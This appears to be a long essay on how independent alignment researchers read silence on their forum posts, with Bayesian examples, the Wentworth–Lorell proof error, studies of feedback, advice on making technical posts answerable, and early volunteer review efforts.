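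Formal venues are short of reviewers' time too. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, received more than 33,000 submissions for 2026, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. In 2025, it required at least one author of every submission to agree to review. Such a rule gets reviews written but can't make people spend time on them. The organisers hid watermarks in the 2026 papers to catch reviewers who gave them to a language model despite being assigned to a policy that banned this. They flagged about 800 reviews and rejected around 500 papers by the reviewers responsible.

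## What silence tells an unaffiliated author, and what it costs

An unaffiliated author who posts a theorem and gets a few votes but no comments has to decide from that whether to continue, rewrite the post or drop the idea.

### Six explanations for an empty comment section

| What happened | What the author should do next |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone saw the post | Show it to people directly |
| People saw the title but didn't read on | Change the title or the opening |
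| People started reading but couldn't follow | Explain more, or find readers who know the background |
| People followed the argument and agreed | Carry on |
| People thought the work unimportant | Defend the motivation, or change projects |
| People thought it was wrong but not worth answering | Look for the error |

All six can be true of the same post, because different readers drop out for different reasons. An author who guesses wrong may, for example, waste a month simplifying a proof that readers followed easily but thought pointless.

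If a post has 60 karma and no comments, people at least saw it, though they may not have felt able to judge it. One LessWrong user enjoys and upvotes Appel's dense decision theory posts but doesn't feel competent to comment on them, and finds it even harder when nobody else has commented. Upvotes don't guarantee quality. Rohin Shah warned in *rohinmshah's shortform* that any given high-karma post has a non-trivial chance of containing what he would consider significant reasoning problems.

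Authors are also bad at guessing how many people have read their posts. *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013) compared Facebook users' guesses with the site's logs and found that people put their audience at 27% of its true size. Across posts by 222,000 users, like and comment counts didn't strongly indicate how many people had seen a post. Facebook posts go mainly to friends, so the 27% probably doesn't apply to a forum. But an author who gets no comments may well be wrong to conclude that nobody read her post.

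### How much silence should change an author's mind

Suppose an author gives her mathematical post a 10% chance of being both sound and important. In the earlier example, a mathematical post that could expect one comment had a 37% chance of getting none. Take that as the rate for sound and important posts, and suppose that the others get no comments 50% of the time. The numbers are invented, but with them Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a post with no comments is sound and important:

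(0.10 × 0.37) / (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.076

The lack of comments therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that her post is sound and important only slightly, from 10% to about 7.6%.

Suppose she writes a strategy post instead, and again starts with a 10% estimate that it is sound and important. Many more people can follow it, so a sound and important strategy post gets no comments only 1% of the time, compared with 30% for other strategy posts. If hers gets none, her estimate falls to about 0.4%. The estimate falls further than it did for the mathematical post because good strategy posts go without comments only a thirtieth as often as other strategy posts, while for mathematical posts the ratio is about three-quarters.

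Getting a comment wouldn't tell the mathematical author much either. If at least one person comments, her estimate rises to about 12%.

If five posts in a series get no comments, the author shouldn't count them as five independent pieces of evidence against the work. The posts probably share the same notation, the same unfamiliar author and the same few potential readers, so whatever kept people from commenting on the first is likely to have affected the other four. Counting each post separately would lower the estimated chance that the work is sound and important to about 2.4%.

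The author could infer more from silence if she knew that three qualified people had read the post to the end. Suppose each would comment on a sound and important post 60% of the time and on any other post 20% of the time. If all three say nothing, her estimate of the chance that the post is sound and important falls from 10% to 1.4%. This result depends heavily on the 60% figure, though, and readers who agree with a proof often have nothing to add. If they comment on a good post only 25% of the time, three silent readers lower her estimate only to 8.4%. She would learn more from one person who had promised to reply whether or not they thought the post was good.

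When an author knows that people read her proof, their silence can also be evidence that it is correct. Suppose she is 80% sure that her theorem is true, and each of the three readers would have a 30% chance of finding and reporting a serious error if there were one. If none of them reports anything, she can be about 92% sure. Their silence can therefore make her more confident in the proof but less confident that anyone needs it. If she doesn't know whether anybody read the proof, silence is only weak evidence for either conclusion.

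### Errors that nobody reports

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof about two variables that carry nearly the same information about a third, as two thermometers in a room do about its temperature. They argued that if someone replaced the temperature with a new variable, drawn using only one thermometer's reading, both thermometers would still carry nearly the same information about the replacement, with at most nine times the original error.

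After about a month, the post had 68 karma and two comments. Jeremy Gillen wrote that one step felt like magic and made him suspicious, but that everything else made sense. Wentworth replied by explaining how they had come up with that step.

The step made all the errors tiny so that the rest of the proof could use a simpler approximation. This approximation is accurate only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. For example, dividing 0.2 and 0.1 by 1,000 gives 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the first is still twice the second.

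About six weeks after the post appeared, or slightly later, Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample while working through the proof for a research project. In the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell admitted that they had seen similar counterexamples in their own tests and attributed them to numerical error. One of the two readers who found the counterexample admitted to having been just as sure of the proof, and had spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before starting to doubt it. Someone soon posted an example in which the error grows without limit, so a larger bound could not fix the theorem as stated.

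Wentworth and Lorell came to think the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. But on 31 October, about two weeks after learning of the mistake, Lorell (2025) posted a proof that used a different measure of error and covered more than the original had tried to.

Gillen and Harwood found the problem because they wanted to improve the bound and tested it first. Neither the 68 karma nor the first friendly exchange had given any sign of it. Wentworth is well known on the site and other people build on his results, but few people build on a stranger's theorem. A similar mistake in an unaffiliated author's post could therefore go unnoticed for years.

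An undetected error does more damage when later work depends on it. If each post in a series of five has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each relies on all the earlier ones, the last post has a 41% chance of containing or relying on a serious mistake. Nobody seems to have checked a sample of forum proofs to find out how common such errors are.

### Losing the will to continue

In the comments on *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, one researcher wrote that any kind of interaction was deeply motivating and its absence demotivating. Murphy thought that even a 10% chance that an author was stuck for lack of feedback would justify bringing a post back to people's attention, and that authors might be too shy to repost their own work.

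Studies of other sites suggest that people who get no response are more likely to leave. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied four large news sites where readers rate each other's comments, and found that commenters who got no feedback were the most likely to leave. *The Effect of Social Feedback in a Reddit Weight Loss Community* (2016) reported that feedback on a person's first post raised the probability that they would return by 14% to 24%. But people who get replies may write better posts or care more about the subject, in which case some of them would have stayed anyway.

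Wikipedia provides a better test. It assigns each new account a volunteer mentor at random, and about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship*, used the first questions of 34,073 people to compare newcomers who got a reply with similar newcomers who didn't. In the two weeks after a reply, 22% edited an article, compared with an estimated 20% without one. The difference was about half as large when the researchers counted the two weeks from the same moment for both groups. Most newcomers didn't edit an article in that time, whether or not anyone answered them.

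Replies helped more when newcomers asked how to do something specific or what the rules were, and had no detectable effect on those who didn't know what to work on. Newcomers also edited more when the reply came sooner or stuck more closely to their question, though Zhou and colleagues couldn't show that this was the cause. A theorem takes far more commitment than a Wikipedia edit, and its author may have fewer other sources of encouragement, so the effect on researchers could be larger. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one comment would have kept every discouraged author from giving up.

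### Three unaffiliated authors

First-hand accounts show what people miss more clearly than the statistics do. In *Research Without Permission*, apparently from mid-2025, a woman who had worked on products at a large technology company and as a relationship coach describes trying to enter AI safety without formal credentials. She applied unsuccessfully for several fellowships and for jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere. After each application, she posted the resulting essay or idea in her newsletter. Her regular readers were encouraging, but nobody challenged a premise or helped her think it through, and she couldn't tell whether she was making sense. She wondered whether she was making a fool of herself while everyone politely watched.

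Then she posted her ideas in AI communities, where strangers criticised specific points, and she loved it. They had no reason to protect her feelings, so she found their criticism much more useful than her friends' praise. Her work is conceptual, on subjects such as trust between people and AI systems, which many readers can have an opinion about. An author who posted a new theorem in the same places might have received no comments.

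An independent researcher in London gave a similar account. After nine months of building skills and a few more of research, they had come close to getting jobs at local AI organisations. They thought working alone was a great way to build some skills, but found it hard to learn research without feedback from more experienced people. They suggested that independent researchers in the city work in the same place and update each other regularly.

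*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes its author's departure after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. It names funding as the main requirement, because money makes everything else possible, and says that people had treated the author well. Paul Christiano had funded nine months of work. Silence may have contributed to other departures, but this one shows that an unaffiliated researcher can run out of money first.

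These three people chose to write about their experience. Authors who got no response and quietly left are unlikely to have published an account, as are those who never needed a response. There doesn't seem to be a census that separates independent, grant-funded researchers from people with stable jobs in AI safety, so nobody knows how many authors are in this position.

### Contacts and money

People can also meet collaborators through comments. Gillen's first question about the resampling proof led, within two months, to four people working on the same problem, trading counterexamples and proposing new versions of the theorem. An author whose post gets no comments misses this chance and may not know that anyone else is interested.

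Readers who don't comment can still remember an author's name. One LessWrong user writes literature reviews that reach no firm conclusion and typically get 40 to 70 karma. People often approach this user to commission reviews, and the user assumes that the boring posts nobody comments on helped build this reputation. But the user already had a record of other work, and posts with 40 karma have reached quite a few readers.

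An unaffiliated author has to convince funders who may not be able to judge the mathematics. In an application, the author can link to a thread in which a known researcher tests the definitions and finds them useful. Without such a thread, the funder has only the author's word and a karma score. In a LessWrong discussion of whether funders should support more unknown young researchers, one user argued that thousands of them had decent ideas but probably couldn't prove it. Another replied that funders had already tried this many times, but that it hadn't yet produced any research that changed the field.

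Short grants make the problem worse, because an author could have to apply for the next one, or look for a job, before the first useful comment appears. In the same discussion, staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, said that most of its career-transition grants lasted less than a year and that it didn't expect to renew them by default. Comments on a mathematical post can take longer than that to arrive, as they did for Gelb's introductions to infra-Bayesianism.

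### Moving to subjects that get replies

Authors who keep posting may change what they write about in response to comments. *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media with Predictive Modeling* (Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) studied 7,072 Reddit users who had each posted at least 50 times in six months. It modelled whether a user's next post would be in the same section of the site as the last one, allowing for the user's own preferences and for events that drew everyone to a topic. Comments influenced the choice for 33% of users. Most of these stayed with a topic when it brought them more comments, and the amount of feedback changed the probability of staying by up to 14%, depending on the user.

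*Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014) also found that Reddit users put more effort into communities where they had received more replies. Neither study looked at researchers, and two-thirds of the users in the first one showed no significant effect. A mathematician who has spent two years on a theory probably won't abandon it as easily as a Reddit user moves from one sport to another. But if her essay about AI policy started a discussion, she might write another and have less time for proofs.

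One LessWrong user joked about this with an imaginary series of posts on shooting at a target. A post suggesting that everyone go and look for the target gets 50 points and excited comments. A post by someone who has actually shot an arrow gets 5 points and a comment saying that they missed. A reader objected that many posts of the first kind also get little attention, so people remember only the successful ones. Another defended the preference for such posts, arguing that alignment researchers still disagree about what the problem is and that specific results aren't worth much until that is clearer. On that view, some authors who move away from technical work are responding sensibly to what the field needs.

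### Silence as a filter

Some posts don't deserve a reader's time. One LessWrong author complained that people could dismiss hours of work with a ten-second impression and a one-second downvote. A reader answered that authors get points for value, not effort. Someone buying food at a market cares about its taste and price, not whether it took seven minutes or seven hours to make, and the reader of an essay similarly considers whether it is worth the time and trouble of reading. The author replied that they weren't trying to sell anything and only wanted advice on how to improve their work.

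That reply is fair, but whoever gives it is asking strangers to help with a product they don't want. If a post doesn't explain why its result matters, each reader has to work that out, and it is reasonable for most of them to leave. One user made a related argument about the author's record, suggesting that someone able to make a major contribution to alignment could probably also make a smaller one that is easier to recognise. Einstein was earning a doctorate in physics around the time of his groundbreaking papers, and he presented them in a form that physicists accepted. By this standard, an unknown author should first prove something modest that people can check.

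How well it works to skip posts without comments depends on how often good posts get none. If ten of 100 mathematical posts are sound and important, then at the invented rates used earlier, a reader who skips every post without comments avoids 45 of the 90 weaker posts but also misses about four of the good ones. At the rates for strategy posts, the same reader avoids 27 weaker posts and usually misses none of the good ones. Silence may therefore be a fair way to judge a strategy post but a poor way to judge a theorem, even when readers behave equally reasonably in both cases.

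The filter can also favour work that resembles what established researchers already do. One user described how this might happen if the field is bad at judging research. People would aim to produce work that high-status researchers recognise as good, and those who succeeded would become the next judges. A good but unfamiliar approach would then get no comments, and it would be hard to tell apart from the much larger number of unfamiliar approaches that are bad.

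More comments wouldn't necessarily help. *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* describes a trap for people with unusual theories. Most critics have little time, so they make bad objections whether or not the theory is right. The theory's author correctly sees that the objections are bad but wrongly takes this as support for the theory. If bad objections are equally likely in both cases, then by Bayes' rule they shouldn't change the author's confidence in the theory. An author who has refuted ten careless comments can end up more confident than one who got none, without learning anything about whether the theory is right.

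Murphy nevertheless thought that a possibly bad comment was usually better than none, because a remark that seems obvious to the reader may be what the author needs. This is most plausible for questions and reports of confusion, from which the author can at least learn where somebody got stuck. Hostile comments are riskier. On the news sites that Justin Cheng and colleagues studied, authors whose contributions got negative ratings wrote more afterwards, and the quality of their writing fell.

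One serious reader may be worth more than either kind of casual comment. Some evidence on this comes from the Summer Institute of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an annual economics meeting where some papers have a discussant, who responds to the paper in front of the audience. Rose, Opolot and George (2022) found in *Discussants* that papers with a discussant were more likely to be published in a top journal. Papers whose discussants had published more and had more experience as editors tended to appear in better journals. The organisers may have given discussants to the more promising papers, which would explain part of the difference. But the result fits the resampling case, where two people who worked through the whole proof accomplished more than dozens of votes.

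### Gooen's defence of modest posts

Ozzie Gooen, who writes regularly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, thinks that authors judge themselves against the wrong people. He knows many strong thinkers who quickly gave up writing online, and he has been extremely frustrated by the reception of some of his own posts. He thinks engagement is highly random and often depends on things unrelated to quality. For example, he says a post listing more reasons to dislike the head of an AI company will often do much better than a theoretical post about AI policy.

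Gooen therefore suggests that authors compare themselves with everyone who never writes anything, rather than with the site's most popular writers. He guesses that perhaps 1% of people could write something semi-reasonable for these forums. A part-time writer who earns ten karma a month may be well above most people intellectually, and even a post that few people notice may be more valuable than most other things its author could do with the time. He also finds that writing keeps people sharp, and that writers are easier to talk to about ideas. He advises new writers not to expect comments or upvotes, especially at first.

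People who replied to Gooen mentioned benefits that comment counts don't measure. One said that they and hiring managers they worked with had invited people to apply, and had hired people, because of what those people had written personally. Another pointed out that people who find a little-noticed post through a search or a tag page are likely to be working on the same subject.

Gooen's argument is a good one for someone who writes in the evenings and would otherwise do crosswords, one of Gooen's comparisons. It is weaker for someone who has left a job to do research and is living on savings. That person might otherwise have a job with colleagues who read drafts, or be doing a degree with a supervisor. The argument also gives an author a reason not to be ashamed of a quiet reception, but she still needs somebody to check her proof.

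### The same silence with colleagues

Suppose two authors post equally good theorems on the same day and neither gets a comment. One works at a research institute, where three colleagues checked her proof and found no mistakes. Based on the earlier numbers, that made her about 92% sure the proof was correct before she posted it. The other author is unaffiliated and still 80% sure of his. The lack of comments hardly changes either figure, because neither author knows whether anyone on the forum checked the proof.

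Acknowledgments in economics papers give an idea of how much feedback affiliated authors can get. *Comments are welcome* (Minondo, 2022) followed projects that doctoral students at leading American economics departments began before graduating, and counted the people thanked for comments in the published papers. An earlier version (Minondo, 2020) reported that the median paper thanked nine people. Only 61 of 685 papers thanked nobody. Comments and seminars had a similar effect on theoretical and empirical papers, so theorists benefited from colleagues too.

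Papers with more comments and seminar presentations appeared in better journals. In the 2022 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in both was associated with a 43% increase in journal quality, after Minondo controlled for differences between authors and for which project each student had considered most promising. Comments from leading scholars made more difference than comments from others. The study covers only papers that were eventually published, and authors sometimes thank people who did little, so it can't show exactly how much nine comments help. An unaffiliated author who posts a first draft on LessWrong hopes to get from strangers some of the feedback these students got from people they already knew.

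The affiliated author can also wait more easily for a response. Her salary doesn't depend on comments, her colleagues can describe her work in a reference, and she may hear months later that someone at another institute has used the result. An unaffiliated author whose grant ends in the meantime may have stopped working on her theorem before anyone reads it.

An institutional affiliation doesn't guarantee informed feedback. A doctoral student whose supervisor works in another field may have no colleagues who can judge a post on agent foundations. An independent researcher with two collaborators who read every draft may get better feedback than many researchers at institutions.

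## How authors can make a technical post easier to answer

Joseph Van Name has a doctorate in mathematics but apparently no paid research position. Since 2023 he has posted on LessWrong about machine-learning methods he invented. A comment under one of these posts, *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, complains that people were heavily downvoting mathematics without commenting.

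### Van Name and his readers

Van Name's main method, which he calls an LSRDR, replaces a collection of large matrices with much smaller ones that resemble them as closely as possible. He developed it to test the security of Circcash's mining algorithm. If he trains an LSRDR several times on the same data, he typically gets the same answer, whereas a trained neural network keeps some of the randomness it started with. Van Name thinks this makes his models easier to interpret, which should help with AI safety.

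In an exchange that seems to date from January 2024, Van Name argued that people on the site didn't want to get into much mathematics, however relevant it was to interpretability. A reader who works in software looked at a couple of his posts. One seemed to be only the middle of a longer piece, with no explanation of what problem the method solved or what anyone would gain from it. The reader expected to spend hours and to have to understand nearly all of the mathematics before being able to ask a meaningful question. Van Name explained the problem and the benefit in a few sentences, writing that neural networks are very hard to interpret and that his methods produce systems that behave more mathematically. The reader replied that this explanation belonged at the start of the posts.

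Another reader, who had to work out what LSRDR stood for, gave similar advice about a 2025 post. Van Name had used his method to represent words, so the reader suggested opening with that result, comparing it with a neural network, and putting the mathematics afterwards. Mathematicians could then tell whether the post was worth their time, and others could share it with mathematical friends.

Van Name has a point about silent downvotes. He also replied, fairly, that the posts the first reader looked at were short and contained no proofs because he was reporting patterns from experiments. But the votes don't support his conclusion about the site. His lowest-scoring post had a neutral score after three votes from other people, and some of those voters may have objected to the presentation or thought the subject irrelevant to them.

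The readers are right about the openings, though following their advice might not have got the mathematics checked. The software reader preferred a post from August 2023, apparently *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction*, because it had an introduction and a summary and they could follow it while understanding only part of the mathematics. That post seemed well received but little viewed, and it started a conversation but didn't get a detailed review. One commenter asked Van Name to summarise his whole research programme and say whether he wanted collaborators, employers or investors. He answered that he was looking for investors in Circcash and was willing to consult on his methods.

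The software reader guessed that the August post's title was scaring off everyone except full-time researchers. The other post's more approachable title probably attracted people who then found it full of equations. An author who wants a proof checked may do better with a forbidding title, even if it halves the audience, because the readers an approachable title disappoints can't check the proof and may downvote the post.

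### Writing for people who skim

Vanessa Kosoy advises authors to treat skimmers as a legitimate and important part of their audience. People skim to decide whether a text deserves a closer read, or to find the one thing they need. She recommends a good title, a summary, clear sections, and conclusions before technicalities, so that readers always know where the argument is going. The central points should stand out and make sense on their own. The statement of a theorem shouldn't use terms that the author defines in the middle of the text.

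Someone replied that authors should assume the typical reader is a skimmer, since even careful readers remember only about as much as a good skimmer does. In *Honesty about reading*, Karnofsky says he skims most things and often reads only part of a piece carefully. To understand a nonfiction book properly, he usually has to spend at least as long rereading and writing about it as he spent on the first reading, and few people will do that for a stranger's post.

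Kosoy's advice should help most at the start, when people decide whether to open a post and keep reading. Reviewers still have to learn new definitions, as the reception of her own posts suggests.

An author can also make the later steps easier:

| Change | What it helps a reader do |
|---|---|
| State the claim and its use in plain words | Decide whether to read on |
| Work through a small example | Understand the definitions |
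| List the prerequisites | Judge whether they can follow the post |
| Separate the part that needs checking | Check it in one evening |
| Ask a narrow question | Find something to say |
| Say what kind of feedback would help | Feel free to reply |

A list of prerequisites should name concepts as well as symbols. The software reader pointed out that many programmers on LessWrong learn advanced mathematical ideas without learning the notation used in mathematics texts. They may know what an eigenvalue does but not recognise the formula.

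An author can restate one lemma with all its definitions, so that a reader can check it without learning the whole theory. A narrow question gives readers an unsolved problem, which is one of the things Raemon noticed draws comments. Asking for feedback matters because many people hesitate to interrupt. The software reader thought that interested people from outside the field normally don't comment on a post that looks like a research paper unless the author specifically invites them.

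### A theorem with four words

*Interpreting a matrix-valued word embedding*, one of Van Name's 2023 posts, is a good candidate for rewriting. A word embedding represents each word as numbers that a computer can work with, usually in a list. Van Name's embedding uses a matrix instead, which he thinks could keep a word's different meanings apart. He explains his reasons early, but spends many paragraphs on quaternions, four-part numbers that extend the complex numbers, before defining the embedding.

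To score an embedding, he multiplies the matrices in the order of the words, takes the size of the product's largest eigenvalue, and then takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of words. A further condition stops the matrices from all crowding into a few dimensions. The theorem covers texts in which every word is different. With *d*-by-*d* matrices, the score is at most √(*d*/*n*), and an embedding reaches this maximum exactly when the matrix for word *r* has the form

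*f*(*a*ᵣ) = *u*ᵣ(*u*ᵣ₊₁*α*ᵣ₊₁)*

where the *u*'s form an "equal norm tight frame" and the *α*'s all have size √(*d*/*n*). One reader replied that they couldn't evaluate the idea in the time they would allow for the post, and asked what an embedding of five words would look like on a chart.

Four words are enough for an opening that such a reader could answer:

> This method aims to make language models easier to interpret by representing each word in a text as a matrix. The theorem describes the highest-scoring matrices when no word repeats, so it doesn't yet cover ordinary text. For example, with 2-by-2 matrices, the words in "dogs chase small cats" can be drawn as arrows of length 1 at 0°, 90°, 45° and 135°. Each word's matrix rotates the next word's arrow to its own angle, shrinks it to 0.707 of its length, and erases anything at right angles to the next word's arrow. "Dogs" counts as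 the word after "cats". This arrangement scores 0.707, the highest possible. You need to know matrix multiplication and eigenvalues, but you can skip the section on quaternions. It would help if you checked the part of the proof that rules out other kinds of solution. You can also try a question that doesn't require the proof: is this the only best arrangement, apart from rotating all the arrows together? Counterexamples are especially welcome.

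A reader can work out on paper that the answer is no. The arrows for "dogs" and "chase" are at right angles, and so are those for "small" and "cats". Rotating the arrows for "small" and "cats" together by any angle leaves the score at 0.707. When the four arrows point at 0°, 90°, 0° and 90°, "dogs" and "small" have the same matrix, but in the arrangement above they have different ones.

That would be a substantive comment, because it affects an argument in the post. Van Name reports that repeated training often reaches the same score, and he infers that a trained embedding contains little random information that wasn't already in the data. In the four-word case, two embeddings can have the same score but differ in which words they represent as alike, so equal scores don't justify the inference, though the theorem still holds. Anyone working through the example would also notice a slip in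 the theorem's statement, which restarts the numbering of the words after *r*, a word's position, instead of after *n*.

### Evidence from question-and-answer sites

Nobody seems to have tested whether making technical posts easier to answer brings more or better comments on alignment forums, so most of the changes an author could make are supported only by advice. The closest evidence comes from technical question-and-answer sites.

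In *How to Ask for Technical Help?*, Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli analysed 87,373 questions posted over about a month in 2014 on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Questions with example code had about twice the odds of getting an answer the asker accepted. The odds for questions of 200 words or more were about two-thirds of the odds for those under 90 words.

Calefato and colleagues estimated that one newcomer's long question, which had failed, started with a 9% chance of success. The chance would have been 11% with neutral language, 16% if the text had also been shorter, and 28% if it had also included example code. The same question from one of the site's most highly rated users would have had a 23% chance as written and a 55% chance with all three changes. In this model, then, a newcomer who writes well can do slightly better than a highly rated user who doesn't. Some of the gap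 between newcomers and highly rated users may not be real, because newcomers often forget to mark an answer as accepted. Of 100 unsuccessful questions from newcomers that the researchers read, 38 had received an answer that was at least potentially useful.

These are correlations, and nobody tested them by reposting the same question with changes. People who include code may have done more work beforehand or have easier problems. But readers can try out a small mathematical example, just as they can try out a piece of code.

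Asking about one thing may matter more than writing simply. *An Insight into the Unresolved Questions at Stack Overflow* (2018) compared 3,956 unresolved questions with 4,101 resolved ones. Readability didn't distinguish the two groups, but the unresolved questions were less focused on average.

Narrow questions can get answers even when few people understand the subject. Martin and Pease (2013), in *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, studied 100 questions about group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, on a site for research mathematicians. Although people wrote for readers with roughly doctoral-level knowledge, 78% of the questions got a reasonable answer and another 12% got a partial or helpful one. The site's rules call for precise questions with a clear answer, and the largest group of questions (36%) asked whether a statement was true. The replies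 were mostly informal, and in 37% of the discussions somebody acknowledged an error.

MathOverflow's success may not carry over to alignment theory. People there mostly answered with facts they already knew. Martin and Pease saw little discussion of new concepts or definitions, which are often the main content of an agent foundations post. Still, an author whose new theory depends on a lemma in standard mathematics could ask about that lemma on MathOverflow without mentioning AI.

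### Asking particular people

An author can also write directly to two or three people. In an experiment with emailed requests for help, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) found that people responded less when many others had received the same request. This fits the volunteer's dilemma, and a forum post also asks many people at once.

Separate messages avoid some of this, especially if the author asks each person about a different part, such as a definition, a lemma or an experiment. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply is about 66%. Authors without contacts can find suitable people by looking at who commented on related posts or linked to the same work in later posts. There don't seem to be any figures on how often alignment researchers answer such requests from strangers.

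### Having somebody else explain the work

An interviewer can find out what puzzles newcomers. Before his second interview with Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism, Filan asked people what they wanted to hear about. He told her that many seemed to be putting off reading her posts because the posts looked "a bit mathy" and people weren't sure what they would get out of reading them. He then asked her which insights might tempt them to start.

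He also asked what would go wrong if an agent averaged over the theory's set of probability distributions. They discussed an agent that sees one bit, a 0 or a 1, each day. It has good hypotheses about the even-numbered days but knows nothing about the odd ones. If it treats the odd days as fair coin flips when only a third of those bits are ones, it may fail to learn the pattern on the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can allow for a range of patterns on the odd days, and the theory guarantees it a minimum expected payoff as long as the true pattern is in that range.

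Kosoy used another example to explain why an agent shouldn't describe the world only through its own observations. If somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera, the system might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black, because "all pixels black" is a very simple event from its point of view. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since nothing in physics makes that camera special.

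Listeners can question or dispute both examples without reading the 42-minute post. But the interview came out several months after the post, and it is unclear how many of the post's comments it prompted. An author can instead use the post to ask for a short summary by a reader, which would take less work to arrange than an interview. Any mistakes in the summary would also show the author where the post was unclear.

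### Time and exaggeration

A plain opening, an example and a list of prerequisites take time to write, and a demanding proof may have too few readers for the time they save to exceed the time the author spends. The author may still benefit, because even one extra reader could find a mistake. Constructing the example can also expose an error before anyone else sees the post.

Asking for a particular kind of feedback can discourage other kinds. If an author invites only corrections to a proof, a reader who could explain why the theorem doesn't matter may not comment. One solution is to ask for corrections in the post and start a separate comment thread for objections to the whole approach.

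Authors who shorten a result for the opening of a post can easily overstate it. In *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction*, Van Name applied his method to finding cliques, groups of points in a network that are all directly linked to each other. Finding a clique of a given size is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient method that always works for such problems. He described his method as one of many that give decent solutions in most cases, and expected it to fail on exceptionally difficult networks.

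In his 2025 post, he wrote that trained LSRDRs "can solve NP-complete problems such as the clique problem". The introduction limits this claim to the average case, but the sentence quoted here, which comes later, doesn't. A mathematician who skims to that sentence could take it as a claim to have settled P versus NP, and stop reading.

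## What organised and paid review has achieved

Even a theorem with a clear opening and a worked example needs someone to check it. Since 2021, a few groups have made organised efforts to find readers for alignment research, first relying on volunteers and later paying people.

### Three volunteers and two reviews

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by reviewing Alignment Forum posts in depth (*Reviews for the Alignment Forum*). Shimi admitted that he didn't know how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, he mostly commented on work close to his own. The three planned to publish some reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official review process.

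The reviewers had some posts in mind, but these leaned towards subjects they were comfortable with, so they asked Forum users for suggestions. They would consider any research, but not interview transcripts or lists of surveys. Many people suggested their own posts. One author wanted reviewers to try hard to refute several results, and thought that posts which survived should become known as solid. Another had never had feedback on a post about communication and preferences. A third user advised sorting all the Forum's posts by karma and starting at the top, because flaws matter more in posts that many people like. This would protect readers, but it wouldn't help authors whose posts had gone unnoticed.

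The first review covered Daniel Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a strategy post about how soon transformative AI might arrive. The second covered Abram Demski's "Learning Normativity", a research agenda argued mostly in words. There doesn't seem to have been a third. Although the project began with a question about technical posts, neither review had to check a theorem or an experiment as the post's main claim.

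Jérémy Perret wrote the second review, which summarised Demski's post, looked for its assumptions, and asked how it mattered to the field. Demski wanted AI systems to learn norms roughly as people learn a language, with no perfectly reliable source of correction. Feedback can be wrong, as can feedback about that feedback, and so on. Perret thought language was an awkward main example, because journalists and novelists follow different norms and there is no single ideal usage to aim for. He also thought that one proposed solution, learning to translate what people say into what they really mean, only restated the problem. The post ended with a technical argument about whether a particular design met Demski's requirements. Perret suggested moving this argument to a separate post for a different audience, but didn't say whether the argument was correct.

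The first review, *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, began by misunderstanding Kokotajlo's argument. He had imagined what people could build with 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more computing power than in 2020, which is a trillion times as much. The reviewers wrote that his argument mattered only if such an increase could plausibly happen soon. Kokotajlo thanked them in the comments and replied that he neither assumed nor believed this. He had started from another researcher's forecast, which gave a 50% chance that 12 OOMs would be enough. If his examples persuade a reader to raise this to 80% and scale up the rest of the forecast in proportion, the chance that six OOMs would be enough also rises by a factor of 1.6, and people might reach six much sooner.

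One reviewer realised that he had read "by" as "at" in a key sentence, but still objected that showing how to make something for 10¹² dollars doesn't show that anyone could make it for 10⁶. Another participant made the objection precise with a game using two fair coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second heads, and 3 if both are tails, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Scaling up the other two chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%, but the right answer is 50% each, because the coins are independent. Evidence about 12 factors of ten might similarly leave the chance for six almost unchanged.

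Kokotajlo answered that heads on the second coin also rules out half the ways of scoring 1. He agreed that computing power could work like the coins, but doubted that it did. By then the participants were examining a specific step in the argument, which is what authors want from a detail review. They reached that step because the author could correct the reviewers and both sides kept replying. If the reviewers had only sent a verdict, it would have been based on a misreading.

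*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reports that users nominated the Kokotajlo review itself in LessWrong's annual review. It quotes a passage about AlphaStar, a game-playing system. One reviewer had remembered people shaping AlphaStar's rewards by hand, which would have made human labour a bottleneck in Kokotajlo's scenario. The reviewers checked and found that it had learned from records of human games, which solved part of the problem, and they suggested explaining this in the post.

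Some users worried about public reviews. One pointed out that even highly accomplished authors already avoided posting for fear of losing reputation, and wanted the reviewers to ask permission. Shimi thought that anyone publishing research on an open forum would value a thoughtful review, but agreed that the team should at least tell authors beforehand.

By early 2022, when Murphy went looking for neglected posts, the project was "dead at the moment", according to a comment under *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*. None of the three had enough time for such deep reviews, and lack of time also keeps other experts from commenting.

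### Flags, reminders and bounties

Murphy wanted something less demanding than full peer review, in which at least one person would read each promising post and give a first impression. A commenter proposed letting authors or other users flag a post as needing feedback. The flag would move the post up the front page. This boost would fade, but the site would renew it periodically until the post had enough comments or the author was satisfied.

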